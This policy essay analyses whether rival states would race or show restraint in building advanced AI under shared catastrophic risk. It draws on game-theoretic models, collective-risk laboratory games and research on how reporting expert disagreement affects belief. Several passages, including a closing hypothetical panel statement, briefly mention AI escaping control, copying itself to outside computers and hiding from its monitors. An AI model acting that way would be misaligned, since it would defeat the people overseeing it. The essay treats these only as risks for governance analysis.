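In Roussel and colleagues' model, one state can be ahead, and if its lead is large enough, it may prefer to pause even while the other races to overtake it. A model of equal states leaves out this possibility. When the states are evenly matched, the winner takes all, and there is little uncertainty about what it takes to win, their formulas imply that a mutual pause is stable once ruin is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. Once ruin is about 8.9 times as bad, pausing is the best choice even if the rival races. These figures assume a 15% risk from racing. At 5%, the first would rise to about 2.9.

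The three ranges also appear in a model where the players can change speed at any moment. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two companies whose AI becomes dangerous once it gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome they find. When it is moderate, both racing and "pacing" (slowing down so that safety research can keep up) are stable. When it is high, only pacing is stable. Faster safety research and more patient companies favour pacing. Secrecy makes pacing harder, because a company that can hide its progress can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

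### The argument that states will race at any risk

David Tan argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that fear of catastrophe won't slow the race, however likely the catastrophe is. If a disaster would hurt both states equally, the harm appears in the payoffs from both racing and waiting, so it cancels out when a state compares them, leaving only the advantage of being first. Tan calls this a "suicide region", in which states deploy AI even though they expect to lose by it. A worse catastrophe makes the region larger, because the states behave as before but have more to lose. The Lowy Institute essay illustrates the argument with a product that has a 50% chance of exploding. Nobody would normally build it, but a state might if the prize were the world.

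The cancellation appears in the illustrative model if the rival is racing and a second racer adds no danger. Racing is then worth −1,000p, and holding back is worth −50(1 − p) − 1,000p. Both include the −1,000p term, so racing is better by 50(1 − p), which is positive unless catastrophe is certain.

But the −1,000p cancels only if the rival is racing. If the rival would hold back, a catastrophe can happen only if this state causes it, so the −1,000p appears only in the payoff from racing. Tan's conclusion therefore depends on assuming that the rival will race, as Tan acknowledges. Unlike Abraham and colleagues, who model the choice before a race begins, Tan treats the opponent's acceleration as "the default rather than a strategic choice to be deterred".

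That may be a fair description of a race already under way. The assumption can also be self-fulfilling, since two governments that adopt it will both race, and each will take the other's behaviour as proof.

Even against a racing rival, the cancellation is complete only if a second project adds no danger. Two hurried projects are probably more dangerous than one, because they give an AI two chances to escape and leave both sides less time for safety work. But a government that trusts its own engineers more than its rival's might believe that its winning would make the world safer. It would then race against a racing rival at any value of p.

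A state would also race at high risk if being left behind were as bad as ruin. If both are scored at −1,000, holding back against a racing rival guarantees the worst outcome, so the state loses nothing by racing. The Lowy Institute essay relies on this reasoning when it describes the alternative to racing as guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty. Leaders might well consider defeat as bad as ruin, but most of their citizens would survive it and would presumably prefer it to extinction.

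Tan doubts that "warning shots", meaning AI disasters that fall short of extinction, would slow anyone down. That is reasonable if the rival is certain to race. But a disaster that both governments saw could raise each one's estimate of p and change what it expects the other to do. In the illustrative model, if such a disaster raised both estimates from 3% to 9%, the governments would move from an unavoidable race to stable restraint.

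Tan's remedies include sharing the prize. Suppose a state that raced alone and won had to give its rival 20 of its 50 points, leaving it with 30 and the rival with −30. The limits would fall to 1.9% and 4.8%. A state that puts p at 5%, which previously needed 58% confidence in its rival to hold back, would now hold back even with no confidence in its rival.

### What each side thinks the other believes

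Most published models of states give both sides the same estimate of the danger. Abraham and colleagues write that restraint would need a "common shared assessment" of the risk and ways for each country to check on the other, but they leave out the case where the two countries see the risk differently. Roussel and colleagues leave differing beliefs to future work. Because experts disagree about the danger, the case where countries disagree is the important one.

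Suppose Washington and Beijing each privately put p at 5%. Both have read a joint report that describes experts as divided, and each thinks there is an even chance that the other has sided with the doubters and puts p at 0.1%. A government that puts p at 0.1% will race whatever its rival does. Washington therefore can't be more than 50% confident that Beijing will hold back, which is short of the 58% it needs, so it races. Beijing reasons the same way and also races, even though both governments believe in the danger and would have preferred mutual restraint.

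It would take very little to change this. If each put p at 5.3% instead of 5%, it would need only 50% confidence. If each thought there was a 40% chance that the other had sided with the doubters, its confidence could reach 60%. Even then, restraint would only be possible. Washington would still have to expect that Beijing would hold back, which depends on whether Beijing expected Washington to. (Real players may not reason this carefully, and experiments are a better guide to what they do.)

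In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study a similar problem between companies. Each company fears that its rival may be a "crazy type" that never stops, whatever the danger. A government that dismissed loss of control would look the same from outside, even if it were rational. If trust is low, both companies race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might both stop at once or both race to ruin, and either outcome is stable. With high trust, two rational companies are very unlikely to race forever.

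More transparency can undermine an agreement to stop. In one example, each company sees only about an 8% chance that its rival is rational, but racing is so dangerous that an agreement to stop at the same moment can still hold. If news of a rival's stop travels faster, each company would rather keep going until it hears that the other has stopped, and the agreement falls apart. News must travel about four times as fast as that before it is worthwhile for a company to stop first, trusting a rational rival to follow. Modest improvements in monitoring between states might likewise encourage each side to wait for the other to stop.

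Beliefs about the rival matter much less outside the middle range. A government that puts p at 1% will race even if it is sure its rival is terrified, and one that puts p at 15% will hold back even if it is sure its rival is not worried. When experts disagree, whether a government's p falls in the middle range depends on how it combines their estimates. Both governments would learn from a precise report of the split how many experts were worried, but each would still have to guess how the other had combined the estimates.

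## Laboratory games on cooperation against an uncertain danger

People don't always choose the option that looks best in a payoff table, so economists have paid volunteers to play games in which a group can avert a shared disaster only by cooperating. Researchers designed most of these games with climate change in mind, though they often tell the players only about money.

In the collective-risk game, each player receives some money and decides how much of it to pay into a common fund. If the fund misses a target, everyone may lose what they have left. Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues introduced the game in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). They put students into 30 groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, every player paid in €0, €2 or €4. A group needed €120, an average of €20 per player. If it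 fell short, its members lost all their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%, depending on the group. Players knew this probability from the start. Of the ten groups at each probability, five reached the target at 90%, one at 50% and none at 10%.

A player who pays a fair share in a successful group keeps €20. If nobody pays anything, each player can expect to keep €4 when the probability of loss is 90%, €20 when it is 50% and €36 when it is 10%. The groups facing a 10% risk were therefore right not to cooperate. But half of the groups facing a 90% risk still failed to cooperate, even though the risk was far above the 50% break-even point and they stood to gain a great deal.

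### Not knowing the damage, and not knowing the threshold

Those players knew exactly how much their group had to pay. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when that amount is uncertain. They put 400 students into groups of ten, and each student could buy up to 20 poker chips for the group, ten at €0.10 and ten at €1. Every chip bought earned every player €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each player lost a much larger sum. Before buying, the players proposed a target for the group and pledged a number of chips, but neither was binding.

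Ten groups played each of four versions. In the basic version, a group needed 150 chips, and failure cost each player €15. In the second, the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. In the third, the number of chips needed could be anything from 100 to 200. This is an example of threshold uncertainty, which means not knowing at what point an activity triggers a catastrophe. The fourth version combined both kinds of uncertainty.

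All ten groups that were uncertain about the damage avoided the loss, compared with eight of ten in the basic version. All 20 groups that were uncertain about the threshold suffered the loss. Only four of them had bought enough chips to have any chance of escaping it, and that chance was at most 20%. Groups that knew the threshold bought about 150 chips on average, while those that didn't bought fewer than 80.

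The incentives explain most of this. Suppose the threshold is known to be 150 and nine players buy 15 chips each. The tenth player can either buy the last 15 chips for €6 or buy nothing and lose more than €15. Buying is the better choice as long as the others buy too, so this is an assurance game. Making the loss uncertain doesn't materially change these incentives, because the average loss is still €15.

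If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, one more chip within that range lowers the chance of disaster by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, or €0.20 with the chip's ordinary earnings, so a selfish player wouldn't pay €1 for it. But the chip is worth €2 to the group, so the game has become a prisoner's dilemma in which each player would rather leave the expense to others. Similarly, on the frozen lake, Ann and Ben would both stop at nine steps if they knew the ice would break at the tenth, but if it might break anywhere, each step adds only a little danger and brings them closer to the fishing spot.

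Players who didn't know the threshold also promised more but contributed less. They proposed targets averaging about 166 chips, and many said afterwards that they had wanted to encourage the others. When only the threshold was uncertain, 82% bought fewer chips than they had pledged, compared with 2% in the basic version. Ambitious public promises were therefore poor evidence of what a player would do.

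### How narrow the uncertainty must be

In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg compared five ranges for the threshold, reusing their earlier results for the narrowest and widest.

| Possible thresholds (chips) | Average bought by a group | Groups sure to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
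|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | 150.9 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 153.5 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 117.4 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 112.9 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 77.2 | None | 18% |

In the 145 to 155 version, the six groups that weren't certain to avoid the loss still had a chance of avoiding it. When the range widened to 140 to 160, every group failed.

The theory had predicted a break between those two versions. If X is the loss, c the cost of an expensive chip and b what each chip earns its buyer, players can sustain full cooperation only if the range of possible thresholds is no wider than

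X / (c − b) = 15 / (1 − 0.05) ≈ 15.8 chips

This limit grows in proportion to the loss. If failure had cost €95 instead of €15, cooperation would have been possible under the formula even with a range of 100 chips. Barrett and Dannenberg didn't test a loss that large, so their results don't show that governments need to know AI's danger point to within a few percent. A government that thinks loss of control would be ruinous might cooperate under far more uncertainty than a student with €15 at stake.

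Uncertainty may also shrink as a danger gets closer. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) tested the effect of this with 240 people at an Australian university in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*. Groups of six played ten rounds, and each player had $40. Some groups knew that the target was $120, and the rest knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received an unexpected warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 or $108–$132.

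Groups that knew the target had, on average, a 90% chance of avoiding the loss. Among groups that were uncertain about the target, the average chance was 42% with no warning, 38% with a vague warning and 61% with a precise one. The precise warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game, but the increase in the chance of avoiding the loss wasn't statistically significant. Groups that received the precise warning contributed about $124 on average. Only two of the ten reached the $132 that guaranteed safety, although that required just $22 from each player.

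The AI incidents of 2026 resemble the vague warning because they revealed little about how capable an agent must be before people can't regain control of it.

### Unknown odds and unreliable advice

The players in these experiments knew that every threshold in the range was equally likely. Experts on AI can't give governments such definite odds. In some of the games in *On the Provision of Public Goods with Probabilistic and Ambiguous Thresholds* (Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues, 2014), the players didn't know the odds either. Before these games, one student distributed 52 balls among 13 possible thresholds however they liked, without knowing the purpose. The other students played without seeing the distribution, and someone then drew a ball to set the threshold.

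Groups of six paid €121 on average when they knew the threshold, €101 when they knew only the odds and €83 when they knew neither. Totals also varied more between groups when the odds were unknown, ranging from €26 to €118. But the difference in payments between known and unknown odds wasn't statistically significant once the researchers controlled for each group's opening proposals and first payments. According to *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns*, some other experiments have found that groups do better with known odds, while others have found no significant effect.

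When players didn't know the odds, a group's first payments predicted its later ones well, but its opening proposals did not. The group that ended with €26 had started with €6, and the one that ended with €118 had started with €14. Paying costs a player money, so it is better evidence of willingness to cooperate than a proposal is. For rival governments, the equivalent would be an early, visible and expensive act of restraint, such as leaving a large data centre unbuilt.

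Experimenters don't seem to have run a collective-risk game in which players hear from experts who contradict one another. The closest experiment is by Cox and Stoddard, who had groups of three decide how much to contribute to a project of uncertain value. Each player received a private clue about the value, then exchanged messages with the others. Everyone gained if the messages were honest, but each player could benefit by exaggerating the value to get the others to contribute more. Most messages were truthful, and players acted on them. When the researchers increased the reward for exaggerating, honesty declined and communication helped less.

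Colo and Pommey (2026) used a mathematical model, without human players, to study a single expert who knows how much damage a shared activity will do but can't prove it. In large groups, the expert's warning usually fails to convince the players. The expert cares about everyone, and so wants each player to hold back more than that player would choose to. This gives the expert a reason to overstate the danger, and the players can work that out. The problem should be milder between two states, because each bears a large part of the damage it causes. But the result suggests that even unanimous scientists might struggle to convince governments that think the scientists' main aim is to slow AI down.

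### People playing an AI race

Climate games leave out the prize for winning. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play online as rival technology companies, two to a race. In each round, each player chose between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and earned them more in that round. A race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 points, or the players split them if they were level. But a winner who had developed unsafely might lose everything. The chance of that loss rose with the share of unsafe rounds, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

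Two players who always chose safe development could expect about 59 points each. Two who always chose unsafe development could expect about 27 if the maximum risk was 60%, and only 7 if it was 90%. Yet players chose unsafe development about as often at 90% as at 60%. They responded more to their rival than to the level of risk. When the race was level, a player who had just played safe had nearly twice the odds of switching to unsafe development if the rival had just chosen it. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead. Fernández Domingos and Han found these patterns in exploratory analysis after their original predictions had failed, so other researchers need to test them again.

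*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) tested AI language models in the same game and found that they adopted more extreme policies than people did, which makes them poor substitutes for human players.

In this race, a reckless winner endangered only their own points, so the experiment gives little evidence about whether a danger shared by all players would deter them. But it suggests that players in a race may pay more attention to a rival's last move than to whether the danger is large or very large.

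### Which dispute about AI does the most damage

Experts dispute whether there is a point beyond which people would lose control of advanced AI, where that point lies and how bad the result would be. In the experiments, uncertainty about the size of the loss was the least harmful to cooperation. But Barrett and Dannenberg varied the loss only between €10 and €20, and every player knew that the loss was real. Estimates of the harm from AI escaping control range from a costly nuisance to extinction.

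Doubt about whether a threshold exists matters more. In *Negotiating to Avoid “Gradual” versus “Dangerous” Climate Change* (2014), Barrett and Dannenberg found that groups bought 49 chips on average when there was no threshold, 77 when there was one somewhere between 100 and 200, and 151 when it was exactly 150. Believing in a threshold helped a little even when nobody knew where it was. The study didn't test groups that were unsure whether a threshold existed, but the payoffs in the game imply what such players should do. If a threshold of 150 existed with probability p, a player whose partners were all buying 15 chips would do best to join them only if p was above 35%. In theory, cooperation would survive disagreement that left p at 60% but not disagreement that lowered it to 30%. A larger loss from missing the threshold would lower the 35% limit.

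Uncertainty about where the threshold lies was the most damaging, because it stopped cooperation even among players who all knew that the disaster was real. This is a problem for shared-fate deterrence. If every sceptic came to agree with Bengio, Washington and Beijing would share a belief in the danger, but each could still think that the next model was probably safe. Expert agreement that control isn't guaranteed doesn't solve this problem, because it doesn't show where the threshold lies.

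*One bad apple spoils the barrel*, however, reports an experiment in which an uncertain threshold had no effect on contributions when the group's payments were added together. The uncertainty was particularly harmful when the smallest contribution decided the outcome, because nobody could make up for a careless player. Non-binding pledges helped, especially in this second version. AI is closer to that version, since one country's caution can't compensate for an AI escaping in the other.

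Barrett and Dannenberg recommend that negotiators stop relying on the threat of natural catastrophe to deter recklessness and create penalties of their own, such as trade restrictions. Governments could likewise agree on a clear limit, such as a ban on AI research without human supervision. Violating it might not cause a disaster, so the rival state would have to punish the violation.

These games differ greatly from a superpower's decision. Most of the players were students with a few tens of euros at stake. Other people may behave differently. *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty* (Rocha, Schill and colleagues, 2020) found that 256 Colombian fishers facing thresholds in a resource game kept cooperating on average. No player in the climate games could use a lead to dominate the others, so the results are probably too hopeful for AI. Nor did players have to answer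 to voters, generals or companies with data centres under construction. But two governments can watch each other more closely than ten anonymous students can, and they have far more to lose. The students had no reason to doubt the experimenter's description of the danger, whereas each government has to decide which scientists to believe.

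## Whether reporting disagreement weakens belief and support for action

People who hear that scientists disagree about a danger tend to become a little less sure of it. Their willingness to act seems to change less, and depends on what they already believe and how the scientists word the disagreement. Most of the experiments concern subjects on which experts largely agree, such as climate change and vaccines, so the results may not fully apply to AI.

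### What a small dissent does

Aklin and Urpelainen (2014), in *Perceptions of scientific dissent undermine public support for environmental policy*, gave 1,000 Americans different accounts of how much scientists agreed about an environmental problem. Mentioning even a small sceptical minority reduced support for dealing with the problem. Support was highest among people who were told nothing about the scientific debate, apparently because they assumed that scientists agreed almost completely. Aklin and Urpelainen concluded that a stronger consensus won't win public support unless almost no sceptics speak out. By the same reasoning, a minister who had never heard of the dispute over AI might be more willing to act than one who had read that most experts were worried but some weren't.

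*A review of the effects of uncertainty in public science communication* (Gustafson and Rice, 2020) gives a more complicated account of the same research. It counts 3,331 participants in two experiments and reports that more agreement raised support only among people who already trusted scientists. It lowered support among people who distrusted them, possibly because the agreement looked like collusion. Both accounts imply that dissent lowers support among people who trust scientists, who are also the people most likely to act on a scientific report.

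Koehler (2016), in *Can Journalistic “False Balance” Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?*, tested with 393 Americans whether readers can keep a dissent in proportion when they know exactly how small it is. Each read one statement about economics, along with the true percentages of a panel of leading economists who agreed, disagreed or were uncertain. On a carbon tax, for instance, 93% agreed and 2% disagreed. About half also read two short comments, one from an economist on each side.

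When nearly all the economists agreed, people who read the comments thought there was less agreement than people who did not, even though the percentages were on the same screen. They were also less likely to think that the economists agreed enough to guide government policy. These effects were small, accounting for roughly 2% to 3% of the variation that other factors left unexplained. The order of the comments also affected whether people thought there was enough agreement to guide policy. Their average answer on a five-point scale was 3.25 when the supporter's comment came first and 2.87 when the opponent's did.

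Koehler also ran three experiments with film reviews, in which opposing comments made it harder for people to tell films that critics agreed were good from films that divided critics. The size of such an effect is often given as *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual answers vary. A *d* of 0.2 is conventionally small and 0.5 is medium. The effect was 0.29 and 0.35 in two of the experiments, and 0.59 in the third, where participants had to rate each comment and so couldn't skim it. A minister is more likely to remember a vivid quotation from a famous doubter than a percentage in a table.

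But where economists were split, as on whether a higher minimum wage would cost jobs (38% agreed and 36% disagreed), people saw about as much disagreement with the comments as without them. Expert opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI is much closer to the split over the minimum wage than to the agreement over the carbon tax. A joint report that describes two camps on that question isn't creating a false balance, and Koehler's results give little reason to expect readers to exaggerate the split. The finding that no known method assures control of highly autonomous AI may be more like the carbon tax. If experts accept it as widely as the joint reports suggest, a newspaper that printed a dismissive quotation beside it could make a shared judgement look disputed.

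Clearly stating where most experts stand can help. Northwestern University's *The dangers of balanced climate change reporting* describes research in which people gave less weight to climate-change deniers after reading a statement that emphasised the broader consensus. Writing such a statement about AI requires knowing how expert opinion divides, and the joint reports on AI give no counts.

### How much agreement adds

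If dissent reduces support for action, news of agreement should increase it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) tested this on 10,527 people. Some read that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing climate change, and others read an unrelated message.

The message made people's estimates of scientific agreement considerably higher and more accurate (*d* = 0.47). It had much less effect on their belief that humans cause climate change (0.10), their belief that the climate is changing (0.06) and their worry about it (0.05). The effect on support for public action was 0.02, and the evidence slightly favoured no effect. Someone who had seen the message would give a higher estimate of scientific agreement than someone who hadn't about 63% of the time, and would express more support for action about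 51% of the time.

A third group also read that 88% of climate scientists consider climate change a crisis. This added nothing to their worry or support for action. Većkalov and colleagues suggest that 88% may not be high enough to persuade people, but their participants had guessed about 84% beforehand, so they learned very little from the message.

If a large rise in perceived agreement hardly increases support for action, as these results suggest, then a fall may hardly reduce it, which is reassuring for those who report disagreement openly. But governments might also carry on much as before if scientists settled their dispute about AI. People may be easier to move on AI than on climate change, which is an older and more familiar argument, although Field's respondents barely changed their opinions after reading a short text about AI or technology.

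Before the message, the 449 participants in China estimated scientific agreement on climate change at 76%, the lowest of any national group, while the 362 Americans estimated it at 88.5%. Većkalov and colleagues recruited mostly young, educated people through social media, so these figures are weak evidence about the Chinese public and weaker evidence about Chinese officials. They suggest, however, that readers in two countries can start with quite different ideas of what scientists think, even about a subject this well known.

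Very high agreement can also arouse suspicion. *Learning from and about scientists* (Orchinik, Dubey and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,545 Americans on how strongly they would believe in human-caused climate change if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of climate scientists agreed on it. Among the 847 who received no other information, each extra percentage point of agreement raised belief by about 0.24 points on a 100-point scale, so moving from 50% to 99% agreement added about 12 points.

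As agreement rose, participants rated the scientists in the majority as more skilled but also more biased. That is a reasonable inference, since experts might all agree because they have found the truth or because none of them dares to differ. When agreement rose from 97% to 99%, 54% of participants believed less strongly in human-caused climate change. Random shifts in people's answers would also produce a share close to half, so the result is better evidence that near-unanimity adds nothing to belief than that it weakens it.

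### Disagreement, ranges and gaps in knowledge

Scientists can be uncertain without disagreeing. Gustafson and Rice reviewed 48 publications containing 68 experiments on 38,947 people and sorted the uncertainty those experiments tested into four types. "Consensus uncertainty" is disagreement among experts or conflict in the evidence. "Technical uncertainty" is a range or a probability, such as 7–15 cm or a 65% chance. "Deficient uncertainty" is a known gap in knowledge, and "scientific uncertainty" is the general possibility that later research will overturn what scientists now think.

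Disagreement did the most harm, lowering belief in a message, its credibility or people's intention to follow it in 17 of the publications. Gustafson and Rice report no case in which it helped, though their table lists one apparent exception, a 2006 experiment on electromagnetic fields in which disagreement improved people's view of the state of scientific knowledge. Ranges and probabilities had either good effects or none. Gaps in knowledge had mixed effects, and there were too few experiments on the possibility of later change to show a pattern.

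Gustafson and Rice offer several explanations. People may dislike conflict more than vagueness. They may also roughly average expert opinions, so a dissenter lowers the result. Disagreement is also the only type of uncertainty that supplies evidence against the claim. It is sensible to become less sure for either of the last two reasons.

They also count as negative some effects that are no cause for concern when experts really are divided. In five of the 17 publications, the only negative effect was that people thought scientists were less certain or agreed less. That is a mistake about climate change or vaccines, where scientists do agree, but it is the correct conclusion to draw from a report on the likelihood of losing control of AI.

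The best evidence on ranges comes from van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues (2020), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*. They ran four online experiments with 4,249 people and a fifth with 1,531 readers of the BBC News website. In one of them, people read that the United Kingdom had 1,484,000 unemployed. Some also saw a range, from 1,413,000 to 1,555,000, while others read that the figure was somewhat uncertain and could be somewhat higher or lower. The four online experiments together gave these effects, compared with stating the number alone:

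| | A numerical range | A sentence saying the number is uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| How uncertain the number seemed | +0.43 | +0.88 |
| Trust in the number | −0.15 | −0.55 |
| Trust in the people who produced it | −0.03 | −0.21 |

On the BBC website, giving a numerical range made an unemployment rate seem slightly less certain but didn't measurably reduce trust in the number or in the statisticians. Putting a number on uncertainty therefore reduced trust much less than mentioning it vaguely. The joint reports on AI mostly take the vaguer approach, saying that expert opinion varies.

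A range for AI risk would probably reduce trust more than the unemployment range did. The unemployment range ran about 5% either side of the estimate and described the present. In Rosenberg and colleagues' study, the sceptics' final estimate was 0.12% and the worried participants' was 20%, for an event that has never happened. When van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of their range, readers saw the number as about equally uncertain. This suggests that readers paid little attention to the width, which is the most important feature of a range as wide as the one for AI.

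Newer reviews weaken the contrast between reporting a range and reporting disagreement. *A Meta-Analysis Synthesizing the Effects of Three Uncertainty Types in Science Communication* (Guo, Liu and Chen, 2025) combined 43 articles and found that disagreement slightly worsened attitudes towards the message (*d* = −0.12), as did ranges and probabilities (*d* = −0.15). Neither disagreement nor ranges and probabilities affected credibility. *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies, 23 of which had individually found no effect, and found no overall effect of admitting uncertainty on trust in the source. Scientists can therefore admit uncertainty without losing much credibility, but the advice to replace disagreement with a range is less well supported.

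Landrum and Slater write in *Open Questions in Scientific Consensus Messaging Research* that researchers in this field disagree, "sometimes vociferously", about how to study the influence of consensus messages.

### Whether officials would react like the public

Gustafson and Rice included only messages for the public, but a minister usually hears about a scientific report privately, from an adviser who can answer questions. The average reaction of thousands of newspaper readers is also a poor guide to how a few powerful people will react, especially if those people already favor a particular course of action.

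Officials' existing beliefs may matter more than the average effect of reporting disagreement. In one experiment in Gustafson and Rice's review, news of scientific disagreement over vaccine safety made supporters of vaccination more supportive and opponents less supportive. If officials react that way, the same account of disagreement over AI could strengthen both an American official's doubt about the danger and a Chinese official's belief in it.

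Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, found that admitting uncertainty made people trust a source less when the evidence fitted their existing beliefs, and more when it went against them. An official who thinks loss of control is science fiction might therefore give a warning a fairer hearing if the scientists behind it admitted their doubts, while an official who was already frightened might trust it less. But the effects on trust seemed to be separate from the effects on belief, so the sceptical official might trust the scientists more without becoming any more worried.

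Gustafson and Rice describe research in which people who saw science as a continuing debate responded better to uncertainty about climate change than people who saw it as uncovering absolute truths. Scientific advisers probably hold the first view more often than their ministers do. Guo and colleagues found that reactions also vary with how strongly a culture avoids uncertainty, which is another reason not to assume that Americans and Chinese would react alike.

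### The case for one voice

Some people argue on practical grounds that a scientific panel should present a single view, because any dissent it publishes gives an excuse to people who want to ignore its warning. Campaigns against climate science and tobacco research claimed for decades that the science was unsettled. A company or ministry that wanted to build superintelligence quickly could accurately quote an official report as saying that some experts find loss of control implausible.

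Supporters of candour can reply that the public already hears from doubters such as LeCun, who gives interviews to newspapers on several continents. A panel that left out their view wouldn't stop anyone from hearing it, and would lose the chance to report how many experts share it. Warning people in advance can also limit the damage. Gustafson and Rice list two experiments in which misleading claims of disagreement about climate change reduced people's sense of scientific agreement, but not when researchers had warned them about such claims beforehand.

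The philosopher Stephen John raises a more fundamental objection to openness in *Epistemic Trust and the Ethics of Science Communication* (2018). He points out that non-experts can't check most scientific claims for themselves, so they have to rely on scientific institutions to hold claims to high standards. But many people have a false picture of how those institutions work, and expect good scientists to agree and to keep their own values out of their research. If scientists reveal the ordinary arguments behind a sound result, people with that picture may reject it and end up with fewer true beliefs.

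Something like this happened in 2009, when hackers published the emails of climate scientists at a British university. Many readers took remarks about how to present data as evidence of fraud, but several inquiries later found no fraud.

John's argument holds when scientists have a sound result to protect. They have no such result about the likelihood of losing control of AI, so a panel that hid the dispute would mislead even a reader who understood how science works. The argument applies better to the finding that methods of control are missing. If 40 experts quarrelled for months over how to phrase that finding and then all accepted it, governments wouldn't learn much from hearing about the quarrel.

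A false picture of science can also be corrected, at least a little. Orchinik and colleagues gave some participants a paragraph about the long history and foundations of climate science, which raised their belief by about 2.4 points out of 100 beyond the effect of the consensus figure. A defender of John could fairly say that this effect is very small, and that few ministers will read a paragraph about the history of machine learning.

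### The case for candour

One argument for candour is ethical. In Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024), a researcher says scientists have a responsibility to be open about what they don't know and why. The researcher cites the philosopher Onora O'Neill, who holds that trust is valuable only when people place it in someone who deserves it. By this standard, a panel that persuaded both governments by hiding half of what its members thought would have acted wrongly, even if it prevented a race.

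Concealing disagreement is also risky because it may come out later. A scientific panel on radiation once concealed its members' disagreement. If a panel of 40 people from rival countries did the same, any of them could leak it. Dries, McDowell and colleagues tested a milder case in *When evidence changes*. They showed 800 people a fictitious health authority's statement that a new COVID-19 vaccine had no link to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the evidence later changed, people trusted the authority more if it had admitted uncertainty at the start. Evidence about AI changes unusually quickly. For example, Bengio and colleagues' judgement that AI couldn't yet work autonomously for long had lost much of its support within nine months.

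People who want a panel to speak with one voice can answer that it can do so without deceiving anyone, by publishing only what every member accepts, roughly as the UN panel did with loss of control. But readers can easily mistake silence about a dispute for agreement, and then feel deceived when they learn about it.

Reporting only what experts agree on can also leave out the outcomes that matter most. Michael Oppenheimer and three colleagues argued this about climate science in *The Limits of Consensus* (2007). The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change had just projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the end of the century. The range left out a possible acceleration in the flow of the ice sheets, because scientists didn't understand it well enough to agree on a number. It was therefore narrower than what many of them thought possible, and it omitted the worst cases.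 Oppenheimer and his colleagues wanted such reports to explore what experts disagreed about as well as what they agreed on.

The same problem would be worse for AI, because shared-fate deterrence depends on the worst case, and a panel that kept only what every member could accept would probably leave it out. One objection is that readers find extreme outcomes easy to mock, and that finance ministry officials may stop reading a report that includes a page on human extinction. A panel could meet that objection by giving the worst cases their own chapter and stating how many members take them seriously.

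A rival government may also dismiss a unanimous report as political. In *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*, Oweke describes a dilemma for such panels. Too much government involvement damages their scientific credibility, while complete isolation makes their findings irrelevant to policy. Governments approve the summaries of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so each knows that its rival has accepted the wording, but also that diplomats have bargained over it. Governments have little involvement in the UN panel on AI, because richer countries opposed the larger role that developing countries wanted. Four of the panel's 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. A suspicious official in Beijing could easily dismiss a unanimous text from such a panel, and an official in Washington could do the same with one that Chinese diplomats had approved.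 Oweke thinks the panel's legitimacy will depend partly on whether its reports represent diverse perspectives.

Dissent can also be political. A government that intended to race for advanced AI could nominate an expert who doubts the danger so that it could quote that expert's dissent.

Reporting disagreement has an advantage between rival states that experiments on the public don't measure. If a panel never prints dissent, it will publish the same unanimous text whether or not its members agree, so the text is no evidence that they do. But if a panel reports disagreement about the likelihood of disaster and none about whether methods of control are missing, each government has good reason to think that the other's scientists really do accept that the methods are missing. The experiments give modest support to presenting a united view when the aim is to persuade the public of something well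 established. Reporting disagreement still seems the better policy when two suspicious governments are trying to learn what each other's experts think, though no experiment with real governments has shown this.

### One finding in five formats

Suppose a panel of 40 experts estimates the chance that people will permanently lose control of AI by 2040, with ruinous results. Ten members say 0.1%, twenty say 5% and ten say 20%. All 40 agree that no known method ensures control of highly autonomous AI. They also agree that if AI becomes able to copy itself to outside computers and hide from the people monitoring it, the chance of ruin will be at least 10%. The ten who say 0.1% can accept this because they see only a 1% chance that AI will gain those abilities, and 10% of 1% is 0.1%. The twenty who say 5% put that chance at 50%, and 10% of 50% is 5%.

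The panel could report the disagreement in several ways, and an official who would rather not slow down could find support for that preference in each.

| Format | What the panel writes | What a sceptical official could conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion | Ten members say 0.1%, twenty say 5% and ten say 20%. | The experts don't know, so I can use my own judgement. |
| Probability range | The chance is between 0.1% and 20%. | It may be only 0.1%, which I can ignore. |
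| If-then statement | If AI can copy itself and hide from its monitors, the chance is at least 10%. | It can't do that yet, so we can keep building. |
| Absence of guarantee | No known method assures control of highly autonomous AI. | Nothing is ever guaranteed, and nobody has said that disaster is likely. |
| Minority note | The chance is 5% to 20%. Ten members put it at 0.1% and explain why. | A quarter of the panel agrees with me, and I can quote their reasons. |

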